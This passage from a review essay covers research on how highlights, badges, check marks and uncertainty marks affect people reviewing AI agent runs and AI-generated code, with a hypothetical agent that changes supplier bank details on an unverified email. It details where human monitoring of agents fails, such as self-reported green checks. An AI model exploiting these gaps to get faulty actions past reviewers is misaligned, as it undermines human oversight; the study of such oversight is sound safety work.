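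Grouping can also make up for hiding steps if it gets reviewers to open the right groups. In the example, the closed display would match the flat one for step 87 if the reviewer opened the fifth group in 27% of cases instead of 20%. A title such as "Supplier bank details changed" might easily raise the rate that much, whereas "Database updates" probably wouldn't. For the conspicuous fault, the reviewer would have to open the group 60% of the time. The flat list has an advantage only for reviewers who scroll, because 120 steps don't fit on one screen and someone who jumps from warning to warning skips the steps in between.

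Woods has also written that an alarm should give a busy person enough information to judge, without dropping their current task, whether to turn to the new problem. If a badge reads "3 warnings", a reviewer has to open the group to learn whether the warnings are about typing errors or payments. A badge that reads "1 unverified payment change" would let the reviewer decide without opening the group. A color for severity might also help them decide, provided that designers keep the top level rare.

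### What people open when part of the display is hidden

The experiment closest to a closed group is again from luggage screening. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) covered each X-ray image and had participants uncover it bit by bit with the mouse, which let them measure how much of each bag people looked at before deciding. Participants had either 5 or 10 seconds per bag. On half of the trials, they also had an aid that indicated whether there was a threat, with 85% reliability. When a bag contained a threat, the threat was in the same quarter of the image 70% of the time.

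The aid made performance worse overall. People with less time uncovered less of the bags that had no target. They were also faster and more accurate when the target was in its usual quarter, and uncovered less of the image before finding it. The usual quarter worked rather like a group with a badge, because people had a good reason to start there and did worse when the target was elsewhere. The aid reported on the whole bag and its reliability never changed, so the experiment can't show how people change what they uncover when marks are more or less reliable.

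In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) varied reliability across three levels and used three kinds of alarm for subway security. One distinguished only "danger" from "safe". Another had four grades ("danger", "warning", "possible-safe" and "safe"), which makes it a form of priority coding. In the third, the system decided automatically and hid something from the operator. These alarms resemble a badge of varying reliability, but they gave advice about threats in X-ray screening, not about which of several closed groups to open.

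No published experiment appears to have varied the reliability of badges on closed groups and measured which groups people opened. It wouldn't be difficult to run, because each look at a group requires a click, so no eye tracker is needed. Researchers could plant one serious fault in a group without a badge, vary how often badges are right across a long series of runs, and give some reviewers the same runs as a flat list. Comparing the two displays would show how much chance glances help reviewers find the fault, and the clicks would show how many correct badges reviewers see before they stop opening groups without badges.

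## Marked passages in text, AI answers and code

A reviewer who opens a group of steps mostly has to judge text, such as the agent's stated reasons, the emails it read and the results of its actions. A mark on text can point to the evidence for a conclusion, warn that the software's output is uncertain, or name a fault. Experiments with documents, AI answers and computer programs have tested all three kinds of mark.

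### Highlights that point to evidence

Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, tested highlights on document sorting, a common kind of paid online work. Workers read summaries of research papers and decided, for example, whether each study involved people over 60, or they read Amazon reviews and decided whether each was about a book. The instructions said the highlighted text might help.

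Most of the highlights came from earlier workers, who had marked the reasons for their own answers. Two researchers rated each highlight as useful if it could help someone reach the right answer. The rest gave no relevant information or could lead to a wrong answer. In the main experiment, some workers saw no highlights, while others saw sets in which 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the documents had useful ones. The study measured reliability as this percentage of documents, not as a percentage of individual highlights.

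Ramírez and colleagues found that highlighting reduced the effort of sorting documents but did not make workers more accurate, and that poor highlighting could make them less accurate. They also cite an earlier experiment on privacy policies, in which highlighting relevant paragraphs saved time without changing accuracy.

In the early experiments with lists, a wrong highlight mostly wasted time, but here a misleading highlighted sentence could seem to answer the question. The workers could always read the rest of the text, but highlights save little time for someone who reads all of it.

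### Highlighted reasoning

A *chain of thought* is the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its final answer. *HoT* (short for "Highlighted Chain of Thought"; Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) prompted models to tag the key facts in a question and the places in the reasoning that used them, so that software could highlight both in color. The highlights let a reader trace each statement back to the question.

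To test whether the highlights help people check answers, they gave each of 63 students ten answers to arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. One group saw the highlights, and the other saw the same answers without them. Students had up to two minutes to judge each answer correct or incorrect.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
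| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Correct answers that students accepted | 84% | 79% |
| Wrong answers that students rejected | 55% | 72% |

Students who saw highlights were faster and accepted more of the correct answers than students who didn't. They also accepted more of the wrong answers, 45% compared with 28%.

The loss is better established than the gain. Students varied a lot, but if the two groups were about the same size, the 17-point loss on wrong answers is about 2.6 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The six-point gain on correct answers is less than one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

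The scoring may have exaggerated both differences. When a student ran out of time, Nguyen and colleagues recorded that the student had judged the answer "incorrect". The student got credit if the answer was wrong and lost credit if it was right. Students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often.

Some wrong answers that students accepted show how the highlights could mislead. In one passage, a football player kicked three field goals in the fourth quarter. When asked for the number, the model left the third unhighlighted and answered "two". In an arithmetic problem, the model highlighted the right facts but skipped the final subtraction. In another, it multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097.

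In the two arithmetic problems, the highlights correctly showed where the numbers came from, but not whether the model had used them properly. The same could happen at step 87 of the invented run. A highlight linking "supplier has sent new bank details" to the email would be accurate, because the email did contain new bank details, but it would not show the agent's mistake, which was failing to check who sent the email.

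### Why the average depends on how often the model is right

Half of the answers in the experiment were wrong, but most models do better than that on most tasks. Let m be the share of answers that are correct, c the share of correct answers that people accept, and w the share of wrong answers that people reject. Then

average accuracy = mc + (1 − m)w

Given the students' results, highlights raise the average only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. The table shows four cases, and its last two columns compare students with and without highlights.

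| Share of answers that are correct | Average accuracy with highlights | Average accuracy without | Extra correct answers accepted per 1,000 | Extra wrong answers accepted per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69.7% | 75.5% | 28 | 87 |
| 75% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 42 | 43 |
| 90% | 81.5% | 78.2% | 51 | 17 |
| 99% | 84.2% | 78.8% | 56 | 2 |

Nguyen and colleagues used this formula to estimate how highlights would affect people checking answers on 17 sets of questions. Because the models were right at least 80% of the time on most sets, the estimated average gain was 3.3 percentage points. On one set about spatial relations, even the highlighted answers were right only 59% to 72% of the time, and the researchers estimated a loss of about two points.

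These estimates assume that people would reject the same share of wrong answers no matter how rare wrong answers were. As in cancer screening, people may catch a smaller share when there are few wrong answers to find.

Average accuracy is also a poor guide to whether the highlights are worth having. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who accepts every answer without reading it scores 90%, better than either group of students. At that accuracy, the highlights lead people to accept about three more correct answers for every extra wrong one, so they are worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does less than about three times the harm of rejecting a correct one. That could be true of homework help but isn't true of payments to strangers.

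### Marks meant to prompt doubt

The highlights in that experiment showed support for an answer, so it isn't very surprising that people became more willing to accept it. Uncertainty marks instead signal doubt about an answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested three kinds of uncertainty marks on 192 people with no medical occupation, who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone saw the same AI answers, four right and four wrong, and could open links in the answers or search the web.

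A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty marks. Another quarter saw red shading that showed how uncertain the model had been about each word (the token level). At the relation level, people saw a diagram of the answer's main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with an uncertainty score. At the output level, they saw a single bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer.

| Uncertainty display | Agreed with the AI, all answers | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Gave the correct final answer |
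|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 52% | 66% |
| Shaded words | 73% | 57% | 65% |
| Diagram of arguments | 67% | 52% | 65% |
| One bar | 66% | 55% | 62% |

A table in the paper gives somewhat different figures for agreement when the AI was wrong. Only the shaded words reliably changed overall agreement, and they raised it. None of the displays reliably changed how often people reached the correct answer.

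Shading words raised people's agreement with the AI by about six points, whether the AI was right or wrong. Because half the answers in the question set were wrong, the gains and losses in accuracy canceled out. With a more accurate model, the same increase in agreement would raise average accuracy, but people would still catch fewer of the model's errors than they would without shading.

People who saw the diagram also opened links less often (on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people with no display) and searched the web less often (25%, compared with 34%). They checked less even though they were less confident in their own answers. They didn't agree with the AI more often, which suggests that they studied the diagram instead of looking for outside evidence.

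The experiment does not isolate the effect of detail, because the displays also differed in layout and in how the software calculated the scores. For instance, the diagram marked uncertainty but also reorganized the answer into arguments. The finding of higher agreement with shaded words also needs to be replicated, because the effect was modest and the experiment measured many outcomes.

### Why doubt can turn into trust

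Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that shaded words provide "local reassurance": if a few words are red, the rest of the answer may look safe. They also suggest that people who saw the diagram treated its uncertainty information as a check in itself. A reviewer of an agent run could make the same mistake by reading a confidence score for step 87 instead of opening the email.

Another possible explanation is that the shading often draws attention to words that are correct. A word can get a high uncertainty score just because several others would have fit. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sentence describing Marie Curie as a physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901. She won it in 1903, but a word-by-word score can also make "physicist" look doubtful. A reader who looks up "physicist" finds that it is correct, and may then trust the whole sentence more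 than if they had checked nothing.

The medical experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Some participants used the shading to decide what to verify, and one wanted to double-check answers with many red words. Others found the shading distracting.

Marks might be more useful if they told people what to check and why. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a tool that ranks the doubtful parts of a long AI answer, explains the concern about each and suggests what to do about it. In an experiment, 18 people who could do only a limited amount of checking used their effort more efficiently with the tool than with plain confidence cues, and found the work less demanding. Nobody was tested without marks, so the experiment doesn't show whether people using the tool would catch more or fewer of the errors it doesn't mark than they would with no marks at all.

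### What people infer from unmarked text

Text may be unmarked because software checked it and found no problem, because the software missed an error, or because nothing checked it. Readers usually can't tell which. Warnings on some false news headlines make false headlines without warnings seem more accurate, a version of this problem that Pennycook and colleagues (2020) called the *implied truth effect*.

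Readers can reasonably trust unmarked text somewhat more if the marks are at all accurate. Results from Zhang and colleagues can be used to estimate how much more. They built software that divides a model's answer into short claims and estimates the uncertainty of each. Five people independently checked a sample of 2,000 claims and found that 18.6% were wrong. Among the 80% of claims that the software rated least uncertain, 10.5% were wrong.

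If a review tool highlighted the claims that the researchers set aside, we could use their figures to calculate the hit rate, the share of highlights that are right, and the share of errors in the unhighlighted text.

| Method | Share of claims highlighted | Hit rate | Share of highlights that are right | Wrong claims among the unhighlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-by-word uncertainty | 20% | 35% | 32% | 15.2% |
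| New software | 20% | 55% | 51% | 10.5% |
| New software | 40% | 75% | 35% | 7.9% |
| New software | 60% | 86% | 27% | 6.3% |

When highlights are based on word-by-word uncertainty, the lack of a highlight lowers the chance that a claim is wrong only from 18.6% to 15.2%. With the new software, one unhighlighted claim in ten is still wrong. A typical answer in the study contained about 15 claims. If the software highlighted three and errors were independent, the other 12 would have about a three in four chance of containing at least one error. Errors probably cluster in some answers, which would lower this chance, but a reader still couldn't safely treat unmarked text as checked.

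Highlighting 60% of the claims leaves the fewest errors unmarked, but nearly three in four of the highlighted claims are correct, and a reader has to check most of the answer.

Some errors will stay unmarked even if the software works as intended. Zhang and colleagues trained it to predict how often a model contradicts itself when it answers the same question 20 times. A mistake that the model repeats every time produces no contradiction, and the researchers acknowledge that such errors can't be identified from their training labels. For the same reason, an agent that always accepts new bank details by email would have low uncertainty at step 87.

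A tool could at least make unmarked text less ambiguous by showing which parts it checked. It could also list the kinds of error it looks for, since reviewers would trust a passage labeled "Checked for contradictions with other answers" less than one that just has no red highlighting.

### Developers who start from an automated review

Code review is one of the established jobs most similar to reviewing an agent's run. A developer reads changes to a program, looks for faults and attaches comments to particular lines. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when developers start from an AI's review. They recorded more than 50 hours of reviews by 29 developers, all but one of them working professionals. The AI was GPT-4, which is far less capable than the best models of 2026.

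The researchers planted 48 faults in 12 small programs. Some were logic errors, but most were problems such as duplicated code or misleading documentation. Developers reviewed some programs without help. For others, they started from GPT-4's comments, which they could keep, change or delete. For a third set, the researchers wrote comments covering every planted fault but told developers that the comments were generated automatically.

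The analysis includes 24 reviews of each kind. The second row of the table is the number of issues developers reported minus the number they kept.

| | No automated review | GPT-4's review | Review listing every planted fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported, on average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues the developer added, on average | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Planted faults reported | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
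| Different lines with comments, all reviews combined | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

Developers who started from GPT-4's comments reported more issues in total but added fewer of their own. Some of that decrease is expected, because GPT-4 had already listed issues they might otherwise have found. However, developers also tended to stay near the lines it had commented on. Reviews covered a similar amount of code with or without GPT-4's comments, but those that started from the comments overlapped more. A company that assigns two people to review the same program would therefore gain less from the second if both started from the same automated review.

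The extra issues were mostly minor. Two developers who hadn't taken part rated severity from 1 to 3, though their ratings agreed only loosely. The planted faults averaged 2.2, the other issues that unaided developers found averaged 1.8, and the other issues from GPT-4 averaged 1.6. GPT-4 missed a serious fault that made a program use base 8 instead of base 16.

Developers seem to have searched less thoroughly for the planted faults that GPT-4 had missed. GPT-4's reviews listed 42% of the planted faults on average. If developers had kept those and found half of the rest, as they did when working alone, they would have reported about 71%. They reported 50%, which means they found only about one in seven of the remaining faults. This calculation probably exaggerates the loss, because it combines an average with a median and because GPT-4 may have listed the easiest faults.

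The experiment is also too small to establish that automated reviews make no difference to whether people report serious faults. The estimated effect of GPT-4's review on the odds of reporting a planted fault was almost exactly zero, but the margin of error ranges from about halving the odds to about doubling them. The differences in time weren't reliable either, though they don't suggest that automated reviews save time.

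Developers also didn't feel much more confident with an automated review. They rated their confidence at 3.5 out of 5 when they worked alone, 3.7 when they started from GPT-4's comments, and 3.8 when they started from the review that listed every planted fault. Their ratings would not have shown which of them had seen a nearly perfect list.

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing developers the automated review only after they have finished their own. This order reduced misses in a laboratory experiment with computer marks on mammograms, but using it for code review wouldn't save developers any time.

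### Other evidence on code review

Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which 85 people reviewed code with or without comments from earlier reviewers. The comments helped people find certain types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. The priming effect described earlier, in which one find prompts people to look for more of the same kind, may explain this.

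The order of files can act like a mark. In an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues with 106 people, reviewers were more likely to find a bug in a file that appeared earlier. Designers of review tools may therefore affect what people find by choosing which group of steps comes first.

AI reviewers have improved a lot since 2024. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,000 real changes to open-source programs, each containing a known bug. In July 2026, the best system named the bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time, up from 47.7% for an earlier model in February. The reviewers did much worse on private company code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project.

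Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs in the benchmark before the code changes were merged and missed the other half. The best AI system found 79.6% of the bugs reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. About 64% of the bugs the AI missed were therefore ones that reviewers had also missed. As automatic checkers improve, a growing share of the faults they leave unmarked may be ones that people also find hard to see.

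Yang and colleagues also found cases in which AI reviewers relied on misleading descriptions of a change. A checker that grades agent runs could fail in the same way if it accepted "supplier has sent new bank details" without verifying it.

The benchmark had no human reviewers working with the AI comments, so it can't show whether people still stay close to the marked lines when the comments are better. Yang and colleagues cite an industrial study of 4,335 changes in which developers acted on many automated comments but complained that some were wrong or irrelevant, and changes took longer to close on average. That study doesn't settle whether developers miss more of the faults that the comments leave out.

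### AI critiques of summaries

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with a more encouraging result. Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained models to write critiques of summaries, pointing out inaccuracies and missing information. People who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't.

This result is similar to the code-review experiment's if we count every issue equally. Developers who started from GPT-4's comments reported 11.8 issues on average, 53% more than the 7.7 reported by those without help. The benefit disappeared when the researchers counted only the planted faults, which were more serious. A 50% increase in flaws found could likewise include many minor ones.

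The tasks may also explain part of the difference. A person can often check a criticism of a summary by comparing one sentence with the original text, while a fault in a program may depend on several parts of the code. Recchia and colleagues note that the tasks in the 2022 experiment were relatively simple, and that harder problems may contain errors only an expert can recognize. On those problems, critiques may miss more of the important flaws, and people may be less able to judge the criticisms.

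As with computer marks on mammograms, a better overall count can also hide misses among the unmarked items. In the invented run, an automatic critic could greatly increase the number of flaws found by leading the reviewer to all nine harmless faults, even if the reviewer never noticed the changed bank account.

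## People checking an agent's run with check marks and highlights

Critiques and warnings draw a reviewer's attention to possible errors. Many agent tools also mark what went right, usually with a green check beside a step or requirement.

Check marks might reduce the implied truth effect, in which warnings on some items make the unmarked ones look sound. If the tool puts a check mark on every step that passed, an unmarked step either didn't pass or wasn't checked. But a wrong check mark can be worse than none. At Milford Haven, for example, an indicator showed a closed valve as "open".

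How much a check is worth depends on how many failures get one too. Write p for the share of a task's requirements that the agent failed to meet, and g for the share of those failures that have a check anyway. If every requirement the agent did meet has a check, then

chance that a checked requirement is unmet = gp / (gp + 1 − p)

Suppose the agent fails one requirement in ten, and every requirement it meets gets a check. If 30% of the failures also get a check, 3.2% of checked requirements are unmet. That share rises to 7.2% if 70% of the failures get one. If all of them do, it is 10%, the same as the agent's overall failure rate, so the checks don't help reviewers find failures.

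An agent that grades its own work will probably do badly on this measure. It can report the failures it notices, but it will put a check mark on every failure it misses. Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington tested check marks of this kind.

### From a plain trace to a checklist

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. The agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser. Its trace lists each action with a short explanation, stores screenshots, and lets the reader collapse groups of actions into summaries.

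In the first study, people gave the agent three tasks at once and checked its work with this plain trace. One of nine completed attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping cart went wrong, as did five of ten to list a recipe site's tuna appetizers and ten of 12 to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed the estimate, but none of them arrived at the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed a log entry that there were three items in the cart, when there were only two.

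The second study tested three shorter summaries, with the full trace still available. One was a flowchart of the main actions, and another was a short text with links to screenshots. The third, a "specification", listed the assumptions the agent had made and the task's requirements, with a check mark beside each requirement the agent had completed. Participants judged answers the agent had already produced, and caught 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the text and 15 of 23 with the specification. Each summary was paired with different questions, which may explain part of the difference.

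People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. That may be why the flowchart did worst, since a sensible plan looks the same whether or not the agent carried out each step properly. One participant liked the specification best because it showed what the agent could not find.

### Green checks on the agent's word

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the specification. Each requirement had a green check if the agent had completed it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement took the reader to highlighted evidence in the trace and screenshots. The display also listed assumptions and included a short summary and links to the original websites.

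Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with this display and four with a plain trace. Half the answers were wrong. People had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

The researchers placed the marks by hand, based on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly stated that it had met a requirement, that requirement got a green check. This is realistic for a tool that has only the trace to work from, but it means that a check made the agent's claim easier to notice without adding any evidence for it.

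A checklist for the invented run might include "supplier records updated" and "payments prepared", both true and both marked with green checks. It would include "bank changes confirmed with the supplier" only if someone had thought to add it. The list of assumptions is more likely to expose the fault at step 87, because it could include "assumed that the email came from the supplier". But a person or program would first have to recognize that the agent had made that assumption.

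### Equal detection, higher confidence

People judged 77% of answers correctly with the marked trace and 73% with the plain one. The table breaks this down, with counts calculated from the published percentages and averages. Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 7.

| The agent's answer | The person's verdict | Plain trace | Marked trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Rejected | 13 answers, confidence 3.54 | 13 answers, confidence 4.23 |
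| Wrong | Accepted | 11 answers, confidence 3.64 | 11 answers, confidence 4.82 |
| Right | Accepted | 22 answers, confidence 5.05 | 24 answers, confidence 4.71 |
| Right | Rejected | 2 answers, confidence 1.50 | none |

People caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers in both conditions. The difference in accuracy comes entirely from two right answers that people with the plain trace rejected with little confidence.

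Twenty-four wrong answers per condition are too few to show that the marks had no effect on detection. If we treat the answers as independent, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 28 points worse to 28 better. That range includes the 17-point loss among the students who checked highlighted reasoning.

The marks may have saved some time. When people correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the marked trace and 271 with the plain one, but this difference could be due to chance.

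The effect on confidence was larger. People who wrongly accepted an answer rated their confidence at 4.82 with the marked trace and 3.64 with the plain one. The difference is 0.85 standard deviations after a correction for small samples (Hedges' g), which is large by convention. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the effect could be anywhere from almost zero to very large.

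With the plain trace, people were also 1.4 points less confident in the wrong answers they accepted than in the right ones, but with the marked trace they were about equally confident in both. A company that sends low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer would therefore tend to send the mistakes if its first reviewers used the plain trace, but would do little better than choosing approvals at random if they used the marked one.

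### Did the checks raise confidence?

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that incorrect check marks may have contributed to the higher confidence, because a column of green checks is so visible. That's a reasonable guess, but the experiment can't confirm it because the checks appeared together with the highlights, the assumptions, the summary and the links, and any of these could have made people feel that they had examined an answer properly.

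The comparison is also weaker than it looks. Each condition had 11 wrongly accepted answers, but the two sets may involve different questions or different mixes of cautious and confident people.

In the table, confidence in correctly accepted answers was slightly lower with the marks than without them (4.71 compared with 5.05). This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, that green checks reassure people. They should reassure people at least as much when the answer is right as when it is wrong, since most of the checks are then presumably correct. The list of assumptions may have raised doubts that offset the checks, or the drop may be chance. Researchers could test this by keeping the new display and removing only the checks.

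Participants' comments about the display were mixed. One distrusted the checks because they made the system seem completely certain. Another explained a verdict by saying that the plan, requirements and assumptions all made sense, but these describe what the agent set out to do and can make sense even if the agent did it badly. Participants also tended to check what was easy, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere.

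Many participants did the task themselves in the browser, which may have reduced the difference between the two conditions. Several said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life. If so, the marks could have a stronger effect, whether helpful or harmful, in ordinary use than in this experiment.

### Faulty code that passes its tests

A positive mark can also apply to a whole piece of work. Programmers usually run automatic tests before adding new code to a project, and a pass works much like a green check on the result. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied what people do when the tests pass but the code is wrong.

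The study's 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it had an obvious defect that made the tests fail. In the other two it had a *silent defect*, which the tests didn't detect. Participants had to get their code to pass the tests before submitting it, but they were told in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

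People fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. But half of the programs in this experiment that passed the tests at the first attempt were faulty.

One task was to add up a gym member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues used logs, messages and video to trace how far people got in each of the 71 cases.

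| How far the person got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required tests alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Very few people relied on the pass alone. The largest group of failures came from people who did further checks that could not have exposed the defect. One participant described running some test cases in addition to the required tests, then assuming the code was correct because everything had passed. These people needed to know what the tests had left out. A rule that reviewers must open every step or do some checking of their own wouldn't help them much, because they were already checking.

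Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Success varied even more from defect to defect, ranging from one case in 12 to nine in 12.

Halfway through, participants learned how their first three programs had really done. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects before this feedback and 18 of 35 afterward. They were no more likely to do extra checks (about 92% before and 91% after), but their checks exposed the defect more often, and they were better at recognizing it once it was exposed. The feedback barely affected their confidence. Practice may explain some of the gain, but this kind of feedback seems worth giving to reviewers of agent runs, who rarely learn which faults they missed.

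Seeing the tests fail may also have made people more careful for a while. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11, among six people, when a correct program came in between. Overall, they fixed about four in ten silent defects whether the visible failure came before or after them.

Dissanayake and colleagues tracked participants' eyes with special glasses, but analyzed how often and how far the eyes moved, not which lines of code people read. These measures didn't reliably distinguish success from failure, but time did. People took 10.8 minutes on average when they recognized the defect and 5.8 when they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect.

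Because everyone saw the test results, the experiment can't show how many defects people would have found without them. The passing results may have made people careless, or the defects may have been hard to find. A group that reviewed the same programs without test results would help separate these explanations.

### Errors that show up in a diagram

Some displays make faults easier to see without marking any steps. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Trace2Flow, a tool that turns a completed run into a diagram. Each box is an operation, such as reading a file or writing to a spreadsheet, and lines show how information passes between boxes. Opening a box shows its inputs and outputs.

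Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed completed runs. In some sessions they had only a chat window with the prompt, a progress list and the final output, and in others they also had the diagram. They correctly judged whether the agent had completed the task in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram (65%) and 7 of 23 without it (30%). The diagram helped more with some errors than with others.

| Error in the run | Correct judgments, chat only | Correct judgments, with diagram |
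|---|---|---|
| The agent accepted a fictional place on a job applicant's CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The prompt swapped the destinations of two groups of articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The prompt left out one of three spreadsheets | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent read the list of old reviews but didn't use it to filter out duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

The swapped destinations and the missing spreadsheet changed the shape of the diagram. One participant saw two branches where there should have been three. The fictional place didn't change the shape, so the diagram was of little use, and a reader had to question one detail in a document to catch it. The unused list of reviews appeared as a missing line between two boxes, but most people overlooked it.

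All of these runs contained an error, so a participant who rejected everything would have scored 100%. This makes it hard to tell from the overall result whether the diagram helped people find the errors or made them more suspicious in general. Measuring how often they would reject good work would require correct runs. Suspicion is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because most of the people who identified the swapped articles or the missing spreadsheet said the diagram had helped them notice.

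Differences between the two studies may explain why the diagram succeeded in the Trace2Flow study while the flowchart did poorly in the Microsoft study. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the flowchart with other summaries, and people could open the full trace in every condition. The Trace2Flow study compared its diagram with a chat window that showed much less of the process, so almost any view of the steps might have helped. The boxes in Trace2Flow also opened to show the actual data, while the flowchart led to selected screenshots. Two of the four errors in the Trace2Flow study were in the structure of the process, where a diagram has the greatest advantage.

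Those two errors also show a weakness in checklists. In both cases the agent followed the prompt, but the prompt was wrong, so a checklist based on the prompt would have had a green check beside every item. Participants could spot the errors only because they also had a description of what the task was for.

Wu and colleagues reviewed screen recordings to see what people consulted. Those who looked only at the output were right in one of ten sessions, and those who looked only at the diagram were wrong in both of theirs. Those who looked at both, but separately, were right in four of eight. Those who compared sources with each other, such as by checking the output against the prompt, were right in 17 of 23. People chose their own methods, so more careful participants may have done more comparing, but looking at more material clearly wasn't enough by itself.

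A diagram of the invented run would show an email leading to a changed record and then to a payment, with no box in between for confirming the change. The missing box resembles the missing line that four of six people overlooked. A reviewer who already expects a confirmation step would be much more likely to notice its absence.

### Reviewers who skim

The participants in these experiments knew they were there to check something, and most had only a few minutes of material to review. Ordinary reviewing is less thorough. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, asked 14 researchers how they usually review an agent's work. Thirteen said they skim and prioritize outputs that look important, 12 said they ask the agent follow-up questions, and only two said they read the outputs in order from beginning to end. Half said their agents produce too much to review completely.

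People who work this way mostly read the outputs that look important, so marks could influence them more than they influenced the participants in the Microsoft study.

Atlas displays a long research run as a tree with the research goal at its root. Branches show which directions the agent pursued, put off or ruled out, with the recorded reasons. The 14 researchers each reviewed two runs on their own questions, one with Atlas and one with an ordinary chat window and document viewer. The runs took 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 items, mostly papers the agent found, along with hypotheses, experiments and findings.

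The branch labels are a kind of mark because they set some decisions apart from the rest of the run. People had trouble finding the same decisions in the chat log. Eight participants treated the branches the agent had abandoned or put off as a list of ideas to go back to, even though a "ruled out" label might be expected to discourage further attention, as a check does. But these participants were looking for the next experiment to run, and someone whose job is to approve the run might see a closed branch differently.

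Participants rated their understanding of the agent's decisions much higher with Atlas (a median of 6.0, compared with 3.8). Their workload ratings fell from 12.0 to 8.8 on a scale from 0 to 20. But Suh and colleagues planted no faults, and they acknowledge that the study doesn't establish that people verify work more accurately with Atlas. They may not, since in the Microsoft study people's confidence rose while the number of wrong answers they caught stayed the same.

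Six of the participants later used Atlas for about a week. One had understood from a chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, then learned from the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. In earlier interviews, another researcher described finding by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 instead of 2,000. Faults like these would be good to plant in a test of how well reviewers detect errors.

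### The missing experiment

None of these four studies both varied which agent steps were marked and recorded which steps people then opened. Wu and colleagues recorded what kinds of evidence people consulted, but their diagram had no marks. Dissanayake and colleagues kept detailed logs, but the only mark was the test result, which everyone saw.

The central comparison would use one run with one serious fault, such as the changed bank account. Some reviewers would see a warning on the faulty step, some a green check and some no mark, while the marks on the other steps stayed the same. Another group would see the run with no marks on any step. The tool would log which steps each person opened, in what order and for how long.

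Those records would help distinguish the three causes of a miss. If marks on other steps draw attention away, people should use all their time, but fewer of them should open the faulty step than in the group without marks. If people stop too soon, they should finish early and leave steps unopened. If people rely on a check mark instead of their own judgment, they should open the faulty step about as often as the group without marks, but spend less time on it and accept it more readily.

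Varying what reviewers know about the checks would also be useful. Some could see a green check labeled "reported by the agent" and others the same check labeled "confirmed by a separate test." If reviewers trust both equally, they are ignoring the source of the check, which most affects how reliable it is.

Most of the runs should be sound, so that faults are as rare as they are in practice and reviewers can't do well by rejecting everything. The experiment therefore needs many reviews. Suppose people catch 54% of faults without marks, as they did with the plain trace in the Microsoft study, and marks lower this by 15 percentage points. Each group would need about 170 reviews of faulty runs to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, compared with the 24 per condition in that study. If one run in five is faulty, each group would need 850 reviews in total, or about 57 hours of work at four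 minutes per review.

A company whose staff already review agent runs could collect most of this data at little extra cost. It would have to plant some known faults, hide the marks on a random share of runs, and keep the log of what reviewers open.

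## How accurate automatic step checkers are, and what that does to the odds of catching a fault

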